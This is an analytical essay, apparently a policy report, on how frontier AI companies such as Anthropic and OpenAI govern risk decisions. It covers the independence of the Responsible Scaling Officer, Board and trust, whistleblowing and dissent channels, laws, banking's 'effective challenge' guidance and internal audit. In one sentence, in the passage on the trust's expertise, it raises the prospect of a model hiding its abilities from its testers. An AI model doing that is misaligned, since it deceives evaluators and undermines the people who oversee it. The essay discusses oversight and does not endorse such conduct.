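The main objection to choosing a founder as RSO is that he is likely to see things much as the chief executive does. Kaplan and Amodei co-founded the company, have nearly equal stakes in it, and worked together on research into how AI models improve with scale. Both known holders of the post also had senior technical jobs at the company. If Kaplan delays a model, he may be delaying work he helps to direct. He also has to judge evidence about systems his colleagues built.

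Thezvi thinks the central principle of Anthropic's policy is trust, partly because the company can change the policy at any time. In *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, Sharma (2026) urges investors to test whether the authority to pause a release would still hold after a missed revenue target. An officer whose wealth depends on the share price would have a personal financial reason not to pause.

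The reply is that a more independent officer might have far less influence. Colleagues could overwhelm a junior compliance officer with technical detail or leave them out of the meeting where the real decision is made. Kaplan can follow the technical argument, ask for another experiment and expect people to run it. He and Amodei each have one vote through the company that holds the founders' special share. A co-founder would also be difficult to dismiss quietly, and his resignation in protest would alarm staff and investors.

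This is a good answer to the worry that nobody would listen to the RSO, but the critics' main worry is that he would not object, and his rank does little to settle that. The published Risk Reports don't settle it either, because all of them were approved and a reader cannot tell whether the RSO sent back an earlier draft. Anthropic could keep the post senior and still make it more independent, for instance by separating it from research and requiring the Board's consent to appoint or dismiss the officer.

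### How independent the Board and the trust are

The Board and LTBT are the main check on both executives. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes the Board's seven seats as of 7 October, before the flotation. UA.News' *Astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs joins Anthropic trust* lists the trustees as of later that month.

| Body | Members in October 2026 | Who chooses them |
|---|---|---|
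| Board | Dario Amodei; Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president | Common shareholders |
| Board | Yasmin Razavi | Preferred shareholders with votes |
| Board | Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former White House official; Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of Novartis; one vacancy | LTBT |
| LTBT | Neil "Buddy" Shah, a global health leader; Richard Fontaine, a national security expert; Ben Bernanke, former chair of the Federal Reserve; Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist; one vacancy | The existing trustees |

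The case for independence rests mainly on the trustees. Anthropic (2026) described them as independent of management and investors when it announced Bernanke's appointment in July, and said they hold no equity in the company. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October, states that the LTBT has general authority to elect and remove a majority of the directors. Both members of the Board's safety and risk committee, Narasimhan and Liddell, hold seats that the trust fills. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that Hastings is the lead independent director.

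The vacant Board seat made a tie possible between the trust's three directors and the three others, two of whom ran the company. Loops notes that the chief executive could break a tie. If a Risk Report had needed the Board's approval and the directors had split along those lines, Amodei could have cast the deciding vote on a report he had already approved. The LTBT would still have had to agree separately, so it could have stopped the decision.

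The Board's chair, Daniela Amodei, is also close to management, as she is the chief executive's sister. She sits on the nominating and governance committee, which the stock exchange usually requires to be independent. Anthropic is exempt from that rule because of the trust's power over the Board.

The founders gained further influence through the flotation, which Anthropic has since completed, according to Conservative Free Press' *Trillion-Dollar Gamble on AI Doom*. Under the prospectus, the founders' special share carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of directors the LTBT does not choose. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi concludes that the founders can overrule the LTBT if the employees side with them. Before the flotation, loops had found nothing in the company's certificate of incorporation that let shareholders overrule the LTBT, and presumed that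 any such mechanism was in the unpublished trust agreement.

Outsiders also disagree about how much power the trust has. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Swiss version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes the trust as opaque but able to stop company decisions. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* emphasises that the trust acts through the Board and cannot directly dismiss the chief executive. Under the Responsible Scaling Policy, the trustees can refuse to approve a Risk Report only when the comparison with competitors plays a major role. In other cases they can request an external review or, in extreme cases, replace directors. Few trustees would replace a director over one doubtful threat model, so the external review is probably the more useful power.

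Thezvi also doubts the LTBT's expertise, and thinks it looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. None of the four trustees is known mainly for AI safety research, though Stubbs has written about how hard it is to reproduce research that uses AI. Stubbs also advises the US government on defence and technology. People with the trustees' experience could well notice an implausible national security assumption or thin evidence for a claim, but they would find it harder to tell whether a model could hide its abilities from its testers.

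## How disagreement is recorded and passed upward

Directors and trustees can act on an objection only if somebody passes it to them, and whether that happens depends a good deal on the kind of objection. An employee may claim that the company broke a rule, for instance by releasing a model without a test that its framework requires. Or they may claim that the threat model is wrong even though everyone followed the rules. A company whose threat model overlooks the trained virologist could still run every test it promised, write an accurate report and get every required approval.

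An investigator can usually settle a claim about a broken rule by comparing what the company did with what it had promised. A dispute over a threat model is about what attackers or AI models might do in future, so the investigator may have nothing to compare. Companies have therefore built different channels for the two, and they are more likely to promise an investigation, a deadline or a report to the board for complaints about broken rules. Recorded dissent is a disagreement kept in writing and passed to the people who decide, whether or not it changes their decision.

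| Channel | Claim that a rule was broken | Claim that the threat model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's noncompliance policy | Anthropic investigates and updates the Board every quarter | Not covered, unless the error also breaks a promise in the Responsible Scaling Policy |
| Anthropic's internal feedback on Risk Reports | Possible, but not the purpose | Covered; the feedback goes to the chief executive, the RSO, the Board and the LTBT |
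| OpenAI's misconduct process | OpenAI investigates, but breaches of its AI safety policies must be intentional | Not covered |
| OpenAI's process for AI safety concerns | Covers breaches of the Preparedness Framework, without a formal investigation | Covered; the Compliance team reviews the concern and may pass it upward |

### Reporting a breach at Anthropic

In December 2025, Anthropic published its separate policy for reports that it has broken its Responsible Scaling Policy. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports insiders at AI companies, called the policy partial in *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) because Anthropic had not published its policies for other kinds of misconduct.

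An employee can report under their own name or anonymously, through a service called NAVEX. In the December version of the policy, reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), and reports about the RSO went to Anthropic's president. Anthropic revised the policy in February 2026 and published the revision in March. The revision added more ways to report and a way to ask informally whether something might be a violation. The current Responsible Scaling Policy requires Anthropic to let staff choose who receives a report. The choices must include the RSO and at least one executive who does not report to the RSO.

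Anthropic promises to investigate each report promptly, take corrective action if it is substantiated, and document both the report and the findings. The Board gets a quarterly update on all reports, "whether substantiated or not", so the RSO cannot keep a report from the Board by dismissing it as groundless. Anthropic must also promptly tell the Board about any substantiated report that involves a material safety risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust has no equivalent right to these updates, although its trustees could ask about reports at their regular briefings.

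When a complaint concerns the RSO's own conduct, at least one recipient must be a Board member. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the chief executive's sister, is also a director, so the company could apparently satisfy this rule by sending the complaint to her. That may be awkward for an employee who thinks the RSO and the chief executive were wrong to approve a report together. Giving employees the right to choose an LTBT-elected director as the recipient would solve the problem fairly easily.

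Suppose a biologist at Anthropic thinks the company has ignored attacks on crops. Each Risk Report must explain how the company chose its threat models, so the biologist could report a breach if the explanation were missing. If it is there but the biologist thinks it is a bad one, Anthropic has met this requirement. The biologist might still argue that ignoring a known danger breaks the company's promise to put "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk. But the Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy, and would be ruling on an objection to a report that they had approved.

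Anthropic's public disclosures suggest that missed rules are much easier to record than disagreements. In October 2024 the company disclosed that it had finished some evaluations three days late, and that it had not designed its evaluations in one domain to establish the sixfold safety margin in its policy. Its experts also disagreed that year about which risks to prioritise, but the company described this only in general terms. The disagreement probably mattered more than the three-day delay.

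### Disputing a Risk Report

The biologist would do better to use the feedback stage of the Risk Report, because that feedback goes to the Board and the LTBT as well as the executives. This gives an objection to a threat model a documented route to the top of the company without anyone having to allege a breach first. None of the other published rules provides as clearly for recording dissent over threat models.

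The right is still limited, because Anthropic decides whom to ask for feedback and the executives do not have to answer each objection. If they reject the biologist's argument, the directors will receive the objection but may have to ask why it was rejected.

Employees who were not consulted can read the report later. Anthropic promises to share the final, unredacted version with at least 200 employees and a minimally redacted one with all staff who have regular clearance. Executives have already approved the report by then, so sharing it is a poor way to correct a threat model before a decision. It works better as a check on what the company tells the public, because at least 200 people can compare the published version with the original.

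Employees who complain about redactions in a Risk Report could prompt an external review. If the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research, Anthropic must commission a review whenever the redactions would prevent a reader from judging the overall risk. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each decide that this is the case, so an employee needs to convince only one of them.

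Most of the internal record stays private. Anthropic publishes a version of each Risk Report and discloses where it has redacted something, usually with a brief reason. It does not promise to publish internal feedback, complaints about noncompliance or updates to the Board. It says it "may" announce a substantiated breach that involves a material safety risk. The stress-testing team's review of the pilot sabotage report is public because Anthropic chose to release it.

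Roughly once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside review of whether it followed its own main procedures. The reviewers could presumably check whether the biologist's objection reached the Board, but not whether the biologist was right, since the review excludes "substantive outcomes". AIWI hopes that Anthropic will regularly publish how many reports it receives and what happens to them. AIWI found that no AI company did so as of December 2025, although Anthropic had informally given METR some information on how much staff used its reporting system.

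### Raising a concern at OpenAI

OpenAI accepts both kinds of disagreement under one policy but handles them differently. The Raising Concerns Policy of 12 January 2026 (OpenAI, 2026) distinguishes "Misconduct", which includes breaking the law or company policy, from "AI Safety Concerns". An AI safety concern is any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could pose a risk of harm to customers, third parties or society. The biologist's worry about crops would easily qualify as an AI safety concern.

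This is a change from the previous version (October 2024), in which OpenAI (2024) described AI safety issues as violations of laws, regulation or company policies. That description did not obviously cover an employee who thought that a threat model omitted something but that nobody had broken a rule.

OpenAI makes different promises for misconduct reports and AI safety concerns. For misconduct, it aims to acknowledge a report within two business days, assign an investigator without a conflict of interest, gather documents, interview the people involved and give an update within 30 days. If the report concerns retaliation, the company may check on the person again 30 to 45 days after the case closes. For an AI safety concern, OpenAI promises to tell the employee when the review is over but gives no deadline.

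OpenAI's Compliance team reviews safety concerns with specialists to find out whether the right people are making, or have made, the decision "based on sufficient information". It can then close the matter or pass it to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) or the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC). OpenAI stresses that this is not a formal investigation.

If the biologist worked at OpenAI, Compliance might therefore ask whether the SAG had known about attacks on crops when it approved the threat model. If it had, Compliance could close the case without anyone deciding whether the SAG's choice was sensible. This is reasonable, since compliance officers are not experts on plant disease. The question also helps the biologist, because the SAG cannot have rejected an argument it never heard. But OpenAI does not promise to send the objection to the SAG in writing, or to tell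 the SSC that Compliance closed the case.

OpenAI's rules fit together poorly when someone breaks the Preparedness Framework by accident. In the framework, OpenAI promises to investigate potential noncompliance appropriately. Its newer policy lists noncompliance with the framework as an example of an AI safety concern, which gets a review but no formal investigation. Under that policy, breaches of OpenAI's AI safety policies count as misconduct only if they are intentional. An employee who discovers that someone skipped a required test may not know whether it was deliberate.

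AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) judged the policy the most comprehensive at any frontier AI company. OpenAI had wholly or partly addressed 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations on the older version, though it told AIWI that it had already begun the revision. AIWI's remaining criticisms include that employees who disagree with an outcome cannot appeal it or go directly to the SSC. Compliance decides what reaches the SSC through this channel, and AIWI could not tell how independent Compliance is of the company's lawyers and executives.

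### Disagreement inside the Safety Advisory Group

SAG members have less need of a hotline because they take part in making the group's recommendation. Their disagreement may still go unrecorded, because OpenAI promises to document the group's decision and reasoning but does not promise to record minority views.

Suppose four of the SAG's seven members approve a threat model and three think it omits a serious route to harm. OpenAI could keep its promise by recording only that the group approved the threat model and why. Anyone who read that record a year later, including new members, might assume the decision was unanimous. The secretary could also record the objection, and perhaps does, but no rule requires it, so the SSC might not be able to find out who had disagreed.

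OpenAI also does not promise that the summary employees can request will say how many people were on each side. Including those numbers would help employees judge how settled the question was without disclosing anything dangerous.

### Google DeepMind and the others

Outsiders know much less about the other companies. In January 2026 AIWI listed Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta as not yet having published a whistleblowing policy. A month earlier, it had described them and the French developer Mistral as having published nothing or only fragments. Their staff may well have good internal channels, but outsiders cannot tell whether an engineer at Google DeepMind who disputes a threat model would get an investigation, a conversation or no reply.

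A company can also have whistleblowing policies that it hasn't published. The Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) noted that Anthropic had no public whistleblowing policy in November 2025, but had answered survey questions about confidentiality, retaliation and reports to outside bodies. Anthropic published its policy within weeks.

### The dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements

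Many of these procedures date from a 2024 dispute over what departing employees could say. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, risked losing nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reported that the company was removing some of the more onerous language from its agreements.

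In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, signed an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They objected to broad confidentiality agreements and to a gap in ordinary whistleblower laws, which protect people who report illegal conduct. Many of the risks that worried the signatories were not illegal. The same gap affects an employee who thinks a company has the wrong threat model.

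OpenAI (2026) says it launched its anonymous hotline, the Integrity Line, in April 2024, shortly before the dispute became public. The company published its first Raising Concerns Policy that October. Current and former employees still may not reveal trade secrets unless the law protects the disclosure, and a detailed threat model could easily contain trade secrets.

Anthropic now promises not to impose non-disparagement terms that could discourage people from publicly raising safety concerns about the company. Any agreement it offers with a non-disparagement clause must leave the signatory free to raise safety concerns and to disclose that the clause exists. Disclosure is important partly because other people don't know to ask about a secret clause.

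Better contracts do not prevent a company from dismissing someone. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. The company said it fired her for sexually discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody could prove it was retaliation. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, treats OpenAI's later dismissals as evidence of the same weakness. Koch helps lead AIWI and co-wrote the article with Sayidali and Ganz, so these criticisms come largely from one group of campaigners.

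### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, their internal governance and how they review risk assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model. The companies largely choose the details, so a developer can comply by describing how executives approve a finished assessment, without assigning anyone to challenge the threat model before the tests are built.

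The law's whistleblower rules come closer to requiring recorded dissent. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel through which certain employees can report breaches of the act or activities that pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. An employee could therefore report a threat missing from the threat model without claiming that the company had broken a rule. According to AIWI, the company's duties then include monthly updates to the person who made the report and quarterly reports to its officers and directors. AIWI did not find these commitments in OpenAI's policy, but acknowledged that the company might meet them in practice.

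An objection to a threat model would reach the directors in writing if it were serious enough and the right employee raised it. Many useful objections would not meet those conditions. For example, a reviewer might correctly think that an obstacle is somewhat weaker than the drafters assumed. Correcting the error could change which tests the company builds, but the error would be hard to describe as a specific and substantial danger.

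The law also protects fewer people than its supporters had wanted. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards. The protections now cover employees responsible for dealing with critical safety risks. A salesperson who notices customers using an agent in a way no threat model anticipated may not qualify. AIWI commends OpenAI for not limiting who can use its anonymous channel.

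Companies can sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories agree to assign clear responsibility for overseeing, managing and checking the most serious risks, to give enough resources to the people responsible, and to promote a healthy risk culture. The code's examples of such a culture include allowing staff to challenge decisions about risk, reminding them every year of the whistleblower policy, and not retaliating against those who take concerns to the authorities. A company could do all of this without recording which decisions were challenged or who challenged them.

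European whistleblower law protects more kinds of people than California's. In its appendix for the EU, OpenAI extends its protections to former employees, contractors, suppliers and job applicants, among others, where the law requires it. The EU rules mainly cover reports of possible breaches of EU law. Irish law also covers actions that endanger health or safety, so it might better suit an objection to a threat model. People who go to the press are protected only in limited circumstances, such as when they reasonably believe the public is in imminent danger or when the authorities have not acted on a report in time.

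New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois has also passed a law on frontier AI. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin groups both laws with California's and describes a leaked draft of a federal bill that would override most of their provisions. He attributes the draft to Anthropic. It would stop states from requiring companies to publish safety plans and tests, obtain independent evaluations or report incidents. Those duties give outsiders more information, but a company can meet all of them without recording that a reviewer disputed its threat model.

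None of these laws has a general requirement to record dissent over a threat model. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, might protect more of the people who voice it. The bill would cover current and former employees and contractors. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) explains that they could report a company's failure to respond appropriately to a specific danger, as well as breaches of federal law. Grassley tried to speed the bill through the Senate in late September 2026, but it was still pending in November.

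### Should reviewers put their objections in writing?

The main reason to record disagreement is that arguments are hard to reconstruct after something has gone wrong. An executive may sincerely remember no warning when a reviewer remembers giving a clear one. A written, dated objection shows what the reviewer said and whether it was specific enough to act on. It can also protect an executive who considered the warning carefully and had good reasons to go ahead.

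Written objections are useful even if nothing goes wrong. After a few years, a company could check which reviewers foresaw real problems and consult them earlier next time. New members of an advisory group could see which assumptions their predecessors had disputed. For that to work, the objection has to make a claim that somebody can check later, so a vague one such as "The threat model seems incomplete" would be of little help.

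The company's own record of a disagreement is important because employees cannot safely keep copies. OpenAI's examples of misconduct include taking documents outside its IT system, unless the law protects this, and using unapproved communication channels. These are normal security rules, and a stolen threat model could be dangerous. But a reviewer who leaves may have no proof of having objected, so the record is useful only if the company preserves it and shows it to directors.

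One counterargument is that people write more cautiously than they speak. A specialist who would tell a colleague that an assumption is absurd may write that it "could benefit from further analysis" if the chief executive and the Board will read it. OpenAI reasonably recommends ordinary discussion for most safety concerns, on the grounds that they need a lot of context. In a discussion, the drafter can ask what the specialist meant and fix the problem the same day.

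Fear of retaliation adds to this caution. AIWI cites figures showing that 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the US Securities and Exchange Commission involved people who had first reported internally. Employees may well conclude that internal reporting is more dangerous, though the figures don't prove this, since most people report internally first and a company can only retaliate against someone it knows about. There is some legal basis for their concern, because the Supreme Court has ruled that the anti-retaliation rules of Dodd-Frank, the main US financial reform law, do not cover people who report only inside their company.

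Lawyers also worry that if someone used a route to harm that a reviewer had described in a memo, the memo could help a court conclude that the company knew about the danger. A company might respond by having its lawyers commission the criticism, hoping that attorney-client privilege would keep it confidential, but fewer people might then read it. AIWI found nothing in OpenAI's policy that would prevent the company from claiming privilege over discussions of employees' reports.

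Legal risk is a weak reason to avoid written dissent. A company that ignored a credible warning probably should find that harder to defend, and witnesses can describe a warning even if nobody wrote it down. Unwritten disagreement may also reach people outside the company. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models* reports that in November 2026 more than two dozen sources discussed the dangers of unreleased models with Axios, and that some insiders argued that new training should stop. Some of them may have tried the internal channels first and lost the argument.

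Reviewers who hold back are a more serious problem, because a company could end up with complete documents and worse advice. To reduce the problem, the company could keep early discussion of a draft threat model informal and ask for written objections only once, when the draft needs approval. The biologist would then write a paragraph describing the attack on crops, why the existing tests would miss it, and what evidence would settle the question. The approver would add a reply, and both would go to the board, with the biologist's name removed on request. Anthropic already does part of this for finished Risk Reports. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has publicly promised to do it before the tests are built, when the biologist's paragraph could still change what the company measures.

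## What research and banking practice show about effective challenge

A company can properly record a reviewer's good objection without changing what it tests. US bank supervisors have advised on a similar problem since at least 2000, because banks also rely heavily on assumptions that only a few specialists understand. In banking, a model is a quantitative method that turns data and assumptions into an estimate, such as the probability that a borrower will default.

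In 2011, the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 11-7). Its guiding principle is "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's limitations and bring about changes.

Effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence. Critics have a stronger incentive to find fault if they are separate from the people who built the model, and if the bank's pay and culture support them. They also need enough technical knowledge to follow the model and enough influence to get others to act on their findings. That influence can come from formal authority, rank or the backing of senior managers.

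A critic may easily meet two of these conditions but not the third. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has competence and influence but less incentive to object. An outside virologist may have competence and the right incentives but little influence.

The guidance also warns banks against relying on complaints from the people who use a model. A trading desk will probably object to a model that cuts its profits, but is less likely to question one that makes its risks look small. Similarly, an AI company's product managers may point out every unnecessary precaution in a threat model but never mention an attacker that it leaves out. The company could receive dozens of reasonable objections and still end up with a threat model that is less cautious than it should be.

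### What a validator can block

A validator checks whether a bank's model is sound. Under the 2011 guidance, validators should generally have no responsibility for developing or using the model and no stake in whether it passes. Developers may do some of the checking if an independent person reviews their work.

Before the bank first uses the model, validators examine its main assumptions, the choice of variables and the relevance of the data, and compare the model with alternative approaches. They may also change an input slightly to see whether the estimate jumps. These checks are the closest banks come to reviewing a threat model before anyone builds the tests. After the bank starts using the model, validators monitor it and compare its estimates with what happened.

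Validators should have explicit authority to challenge developers and take problems to more senior staff. If they find significant deficiencies, the bank should stop using the model, or use it only under very tight constraints, until it fixes them. If the flaws are too severe to fix, the bank should reject the model. Risk-control staff should have the authority to restrict a model's use. They can temporarily waive validation procedures, but only with other controls, such as a deadline for finishing the validation.

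A reviewer with similar authority at an AI company might be able to stop colleagues from citing an evaluation as evidence of safety until they had corrected the threat model behind it. This power would be narrower than a veto over a launch, and executives might find it easier to accept.

The Federal Reserve and OCC advised banks to judge independence by "actions and outcomes", since separate reporting lines do not guarantee it. One sign that validators have influence is that the bank has repeatedly changed models because of their work. An AI developer could similarly count the threat models it changed after review. A low number might just mean the drafts were good, but if reviews had led to no changes in three years, the board should probably find out why.

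### The 2026 replacement

Supervisors have since replaced SR 11-7. According to the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a letter dated 17 April, three agencies updated the guidance to reflect experience, industry feedback and advances in modelling. The new document, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps effective challenge but is less specific about who has the authority to stop what.

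| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions for effective challenge | Incentives, competence and influence | Expertise, independence, and standing and influence |
| Pay and company culture | Should support critical review | Not mentioned |
| Using a model before validation | If validation is not feasible, for example because data are scarce, with extra controls | Also in cases such as an urgent business need, with appropriate controls |
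| Serious flaws | Restrict or reject the model | Consider adjusting or rebuilding the model |
| Authority to restrict a model | Risk-control staff should have it | Not assigned; limits on use are one possible control |
| Internal audit | Should assess the whole system of model risk management | Describes its role at banks that use it for this purpose |

The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors will not criticise a bank simply for departing from it, but they can still act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or violations of law. The guidance excludes generative AI and agents, which it calls "novel and rapidly evolving", and leaves banks to choose suitable controls for them. KPMG (2026) reports that the agencies plan to request information on AI models, including generative AI and agents.

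The agencies made the revision because they wanted banks to adapt their practices to their own size and risks. They did not present it as evidence that effective challenge had failed. Still, anyone who recommends banking practice to AI developers should specify which version they mean. The exception for urgent business needs would be particularly risky at an AI company, where a launch date can make almost any review seem urgent.

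### Experiments on assigned dissent

The banking guidance draws on supervisors' experience. Researchers have also tested in the laboratory whether groups make better decisions when somebody has to argue against the favoured option.

Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) had groups work on a business case using one of three methods. In devil's advocacy, some members made recommendations and the others criticised them. In dialectical inquiry, some members made recommendations and the others developed a rival plan from opposing assumptions. In the consensus method, members discussed the case until they agreed. Both methods of structured disagreement produced better recommendations and assumptions than consensus did, and dialectical inquiry produced the best assumptions.

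Because threat models consist largely of assumptions, that last result suggests asking a reviewer to write a competing threat model, perhaps with a different attacker and a different main obstacle, as well as criticising the existing one. However, Schwenk's meta-analysis of earlier experiments (1990) favoured devil's advocacy, the simpler method. Devil's advocacy outperformed the usual approach of taking an expert's advice without organised criticism, but dialectical inquiry did not clearly do so.

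People in Schweiger's consensus groups were more satisfied with their group and more willing to accept its decision. A company that judged its reviews by how participants felt about them might therefore abandon the method that gave better answers.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) compared sincere dissent with three versions of the devil's advocate role and found that sincere dissent was better at stimulating good ideas than any of them. One plausible explanation is that people take an argument more seriously when they know the speaker believes it and is risking some unpopularity by making it, while they can dismiss a devil's advocate as someone doing a job.

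Appointing a critic gives one person an incentive to object, but colleagues may discount the objections because making them is that person's job. Members of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team are assigned their role but may well believe their criticisms, so they fall somewhere between appointed critics and sincere dissenters. Where possible, a company could look for an employee who already doubts a threat model and give that person time to develop the argument.

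The experiments are a limited guide to how disagreement works inside a company. Participants worked on short exercises and did not risk losing a job, a friend or valuable shares by disagreeing. They also all had roughly the same knowledge of the case, whereas the reviewer of a biological threat model may be the only person involved who has worked with viruses. The experiments support organised disagreement in general, but they do not show how many critics a developer should appoint or how much power to give them.

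### Three lines of defence

Companies in many industries divide responsibility for risk into three "lines". The first line is the people who make and sell the product and manage the risks it creates. Specialists in the second line help them and challenge their work. The third line is internal audit, which reports to the board and gives it an independent opinion on whether the other two lines are doing their jobs. Outside auditors and regulators may provide further checks.

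The origins of the three lines of defense model are unclear, but it became much more popular after the financial crisis of 2007–2008. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) cites a survey of 415 heads of internal audit in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, of whom 88% had adopted the model. Among financial institutions the figure was 96%.

The popularity of the three lines model is weak evidence that it works, as Schuett acknowledges. He found no high-quality study of whether the model reduces risk. There is some evidence for internal audit on its own. In a survey of 37 multinational companies in Germany, for example, managers of audited business units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of other units. But the study measured managers' impressions, which an audit can improve without reducing risk.

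Critics' objections to the three lines correspond closely to the conditions for effective challenge. People in the first line may have a financial incentive to take risks. Second-line staff may lack the skill to question specialists, or may work so closely with them that they adopt the specialists' attitudes. They may also see only what the first line chooses to show them. When many people are responsible for the same risk, each may assume that somebody else has checked it.

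Schuett thinks these are reasons to implement the model carefully, and suggests that companies ask how to make it effective instead of whether it is effective in general. That is sensible advice, but it makes the model hard to refute, because its supporters can blame any failure on poor implementation.

### Internal audit at AI developers

Schuett (2023) argues in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that AI companies should add the third line, internal audit. A board's part-time directors depend for information on executives, who may tell them what they want to hear. A chief risk officer could tell the board how large a risk is, and the head of internal audit could then say how far to trust that estimate.

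Under his proposal, auditors would do more than check whether staff followed the rules. They could examine how the company decides which evaluations to run, and ask industry bodies what other developers test. They could also challenge biased interpretations of results, interview staff to find out whether the company takes its safety framework seriously, and receive reports from whistleblowers. For threat models, reviewing the choice of evaluations is the most useful of these tasks, because it could reveal an actor that the threat model omits.

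Schuett also recognises three main limitations:

- **Delay.** OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements before releasing GPT-4. Schuett thinks auditors would plausibly have found flaws in some of the methods, and fixing them could have added weeks or months.
- **Capture.** Senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors who are independent on paper.
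- **Skills.** Few people understand both auditing and frontier AI, so companies would have to train auditors in AI or AI specialists in auditing.

In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) say that such a team could audit AI models and their evaluations, the systems around them (such as security and monitoring), or the company's decision-making. Auditing models gives the most direct evidence about dangerous capabilities, but it is expensive and the findings go out of date quickly. Auditing decision-making is cheaper and the findings last longer.

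With these kinds of audit, one auditor might confirm that the right committee had approved the threat model, and another that each test was accurate, without either checking whether the company was testing for the right threats. The board would have to ask somebody explicitly to check that.

The timing would also be difficult. Gomez and colleagues cite a gap of roughly 110 days between major model releases, so about three releases would pass between annual audits. They suggest auditing different subjects at different intervals. They also favour a team in which an internal head of audit works with outside specialists, and only those who need the most sensitive information see it. An outside biologist could then examine one threat model without seeing the company's other secrets.

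In 2023 Schuett found no sign that any frontier developer had an internal audit function for risk management, though he cautioned that companies might have structures they had not made public. In an earlier paper, he noted that large technology companies, including Microsoft and Google's parent, seem to have internal auditors, but it is unclear whether those auditors examine AI threat models. In *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, one company scored 0% for audit because its framework mentioned neither internal nor external auditors.

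The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI companies signed in September 2026, has a similar division of labour. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary. *US AI accord* (Kumari) lists its four layers as the company's own controls, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor and an independent board committee. The accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method. The internal team and the auditor are supposed to check the company's existing controls, so both could miss a threat that has no controls.

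### Is Anthropic's board a third line?

A 2024 public account of Anthropic's safety plans described the company's board as its third line, supported by the Long-Term Benefit Trust and outside partners. According to the account, the board offered an independent perspective from people who had not helped develop or carry out the plans, and was ultimately responsible for signing off on decisions such as releasing a new frontier model.

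Critics called this misleading. The board then had four members, including two executives and an investor, and the chief executive had helped develop and carry out the plans. A defender replied that the trust would soon be entitled to choose three of five directors, which would make the board reasonably independent even with the chief executive on it. The critics answered that the trust had been slow to use its powers and might choose insiders anyway. By October 2026, directors chosen by the trust held three of the six occupied seats.

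A more independent board would still not be a third line in the usual sense of an internal audit team that reports to the board and leaves it to decide what to do. A board acting as the third line would still need someone independent to tell it whether to believe the executives, and it would be reviewing releases it had approved. Anthropic's directors get criticism from staff and outside reviewers, but neither group has an internal auditor's standing duty to examine the whole system for the board.

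### Where the comparison with banks fails

Banks can often check their models against actual outcomes. Suppose a bank estimates the daily loss that its trading portfolio should exceed on only 1% of days. Over 250 trading days, it should expect two or three larger losses. If it has ten, either the model is wrong or the bank has been extremely unlucky, because a correct model would produce ten or more less than once in a thousand years if the days are independent. This comparison, called back-testing, can expose a bad assumption within a year, even if everyone at the bank believed it.

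A catastrophic threat model cannot be tested this way. Suppose one analyst thinks a certain attack has a 1% chance of happening each year and another thinks the chance is 0.1%, a tenfold difference that could easily determine whether a company should release a model. Ten years without an attack would give neither analyst much reason to change their mind, because the first would have put the chance of that at 90% and the second at 99%. It would take about 330 years without an attack for the evidence to favour the second analyst by 20 to 1, and AI would have changed beyond recognition long before then.

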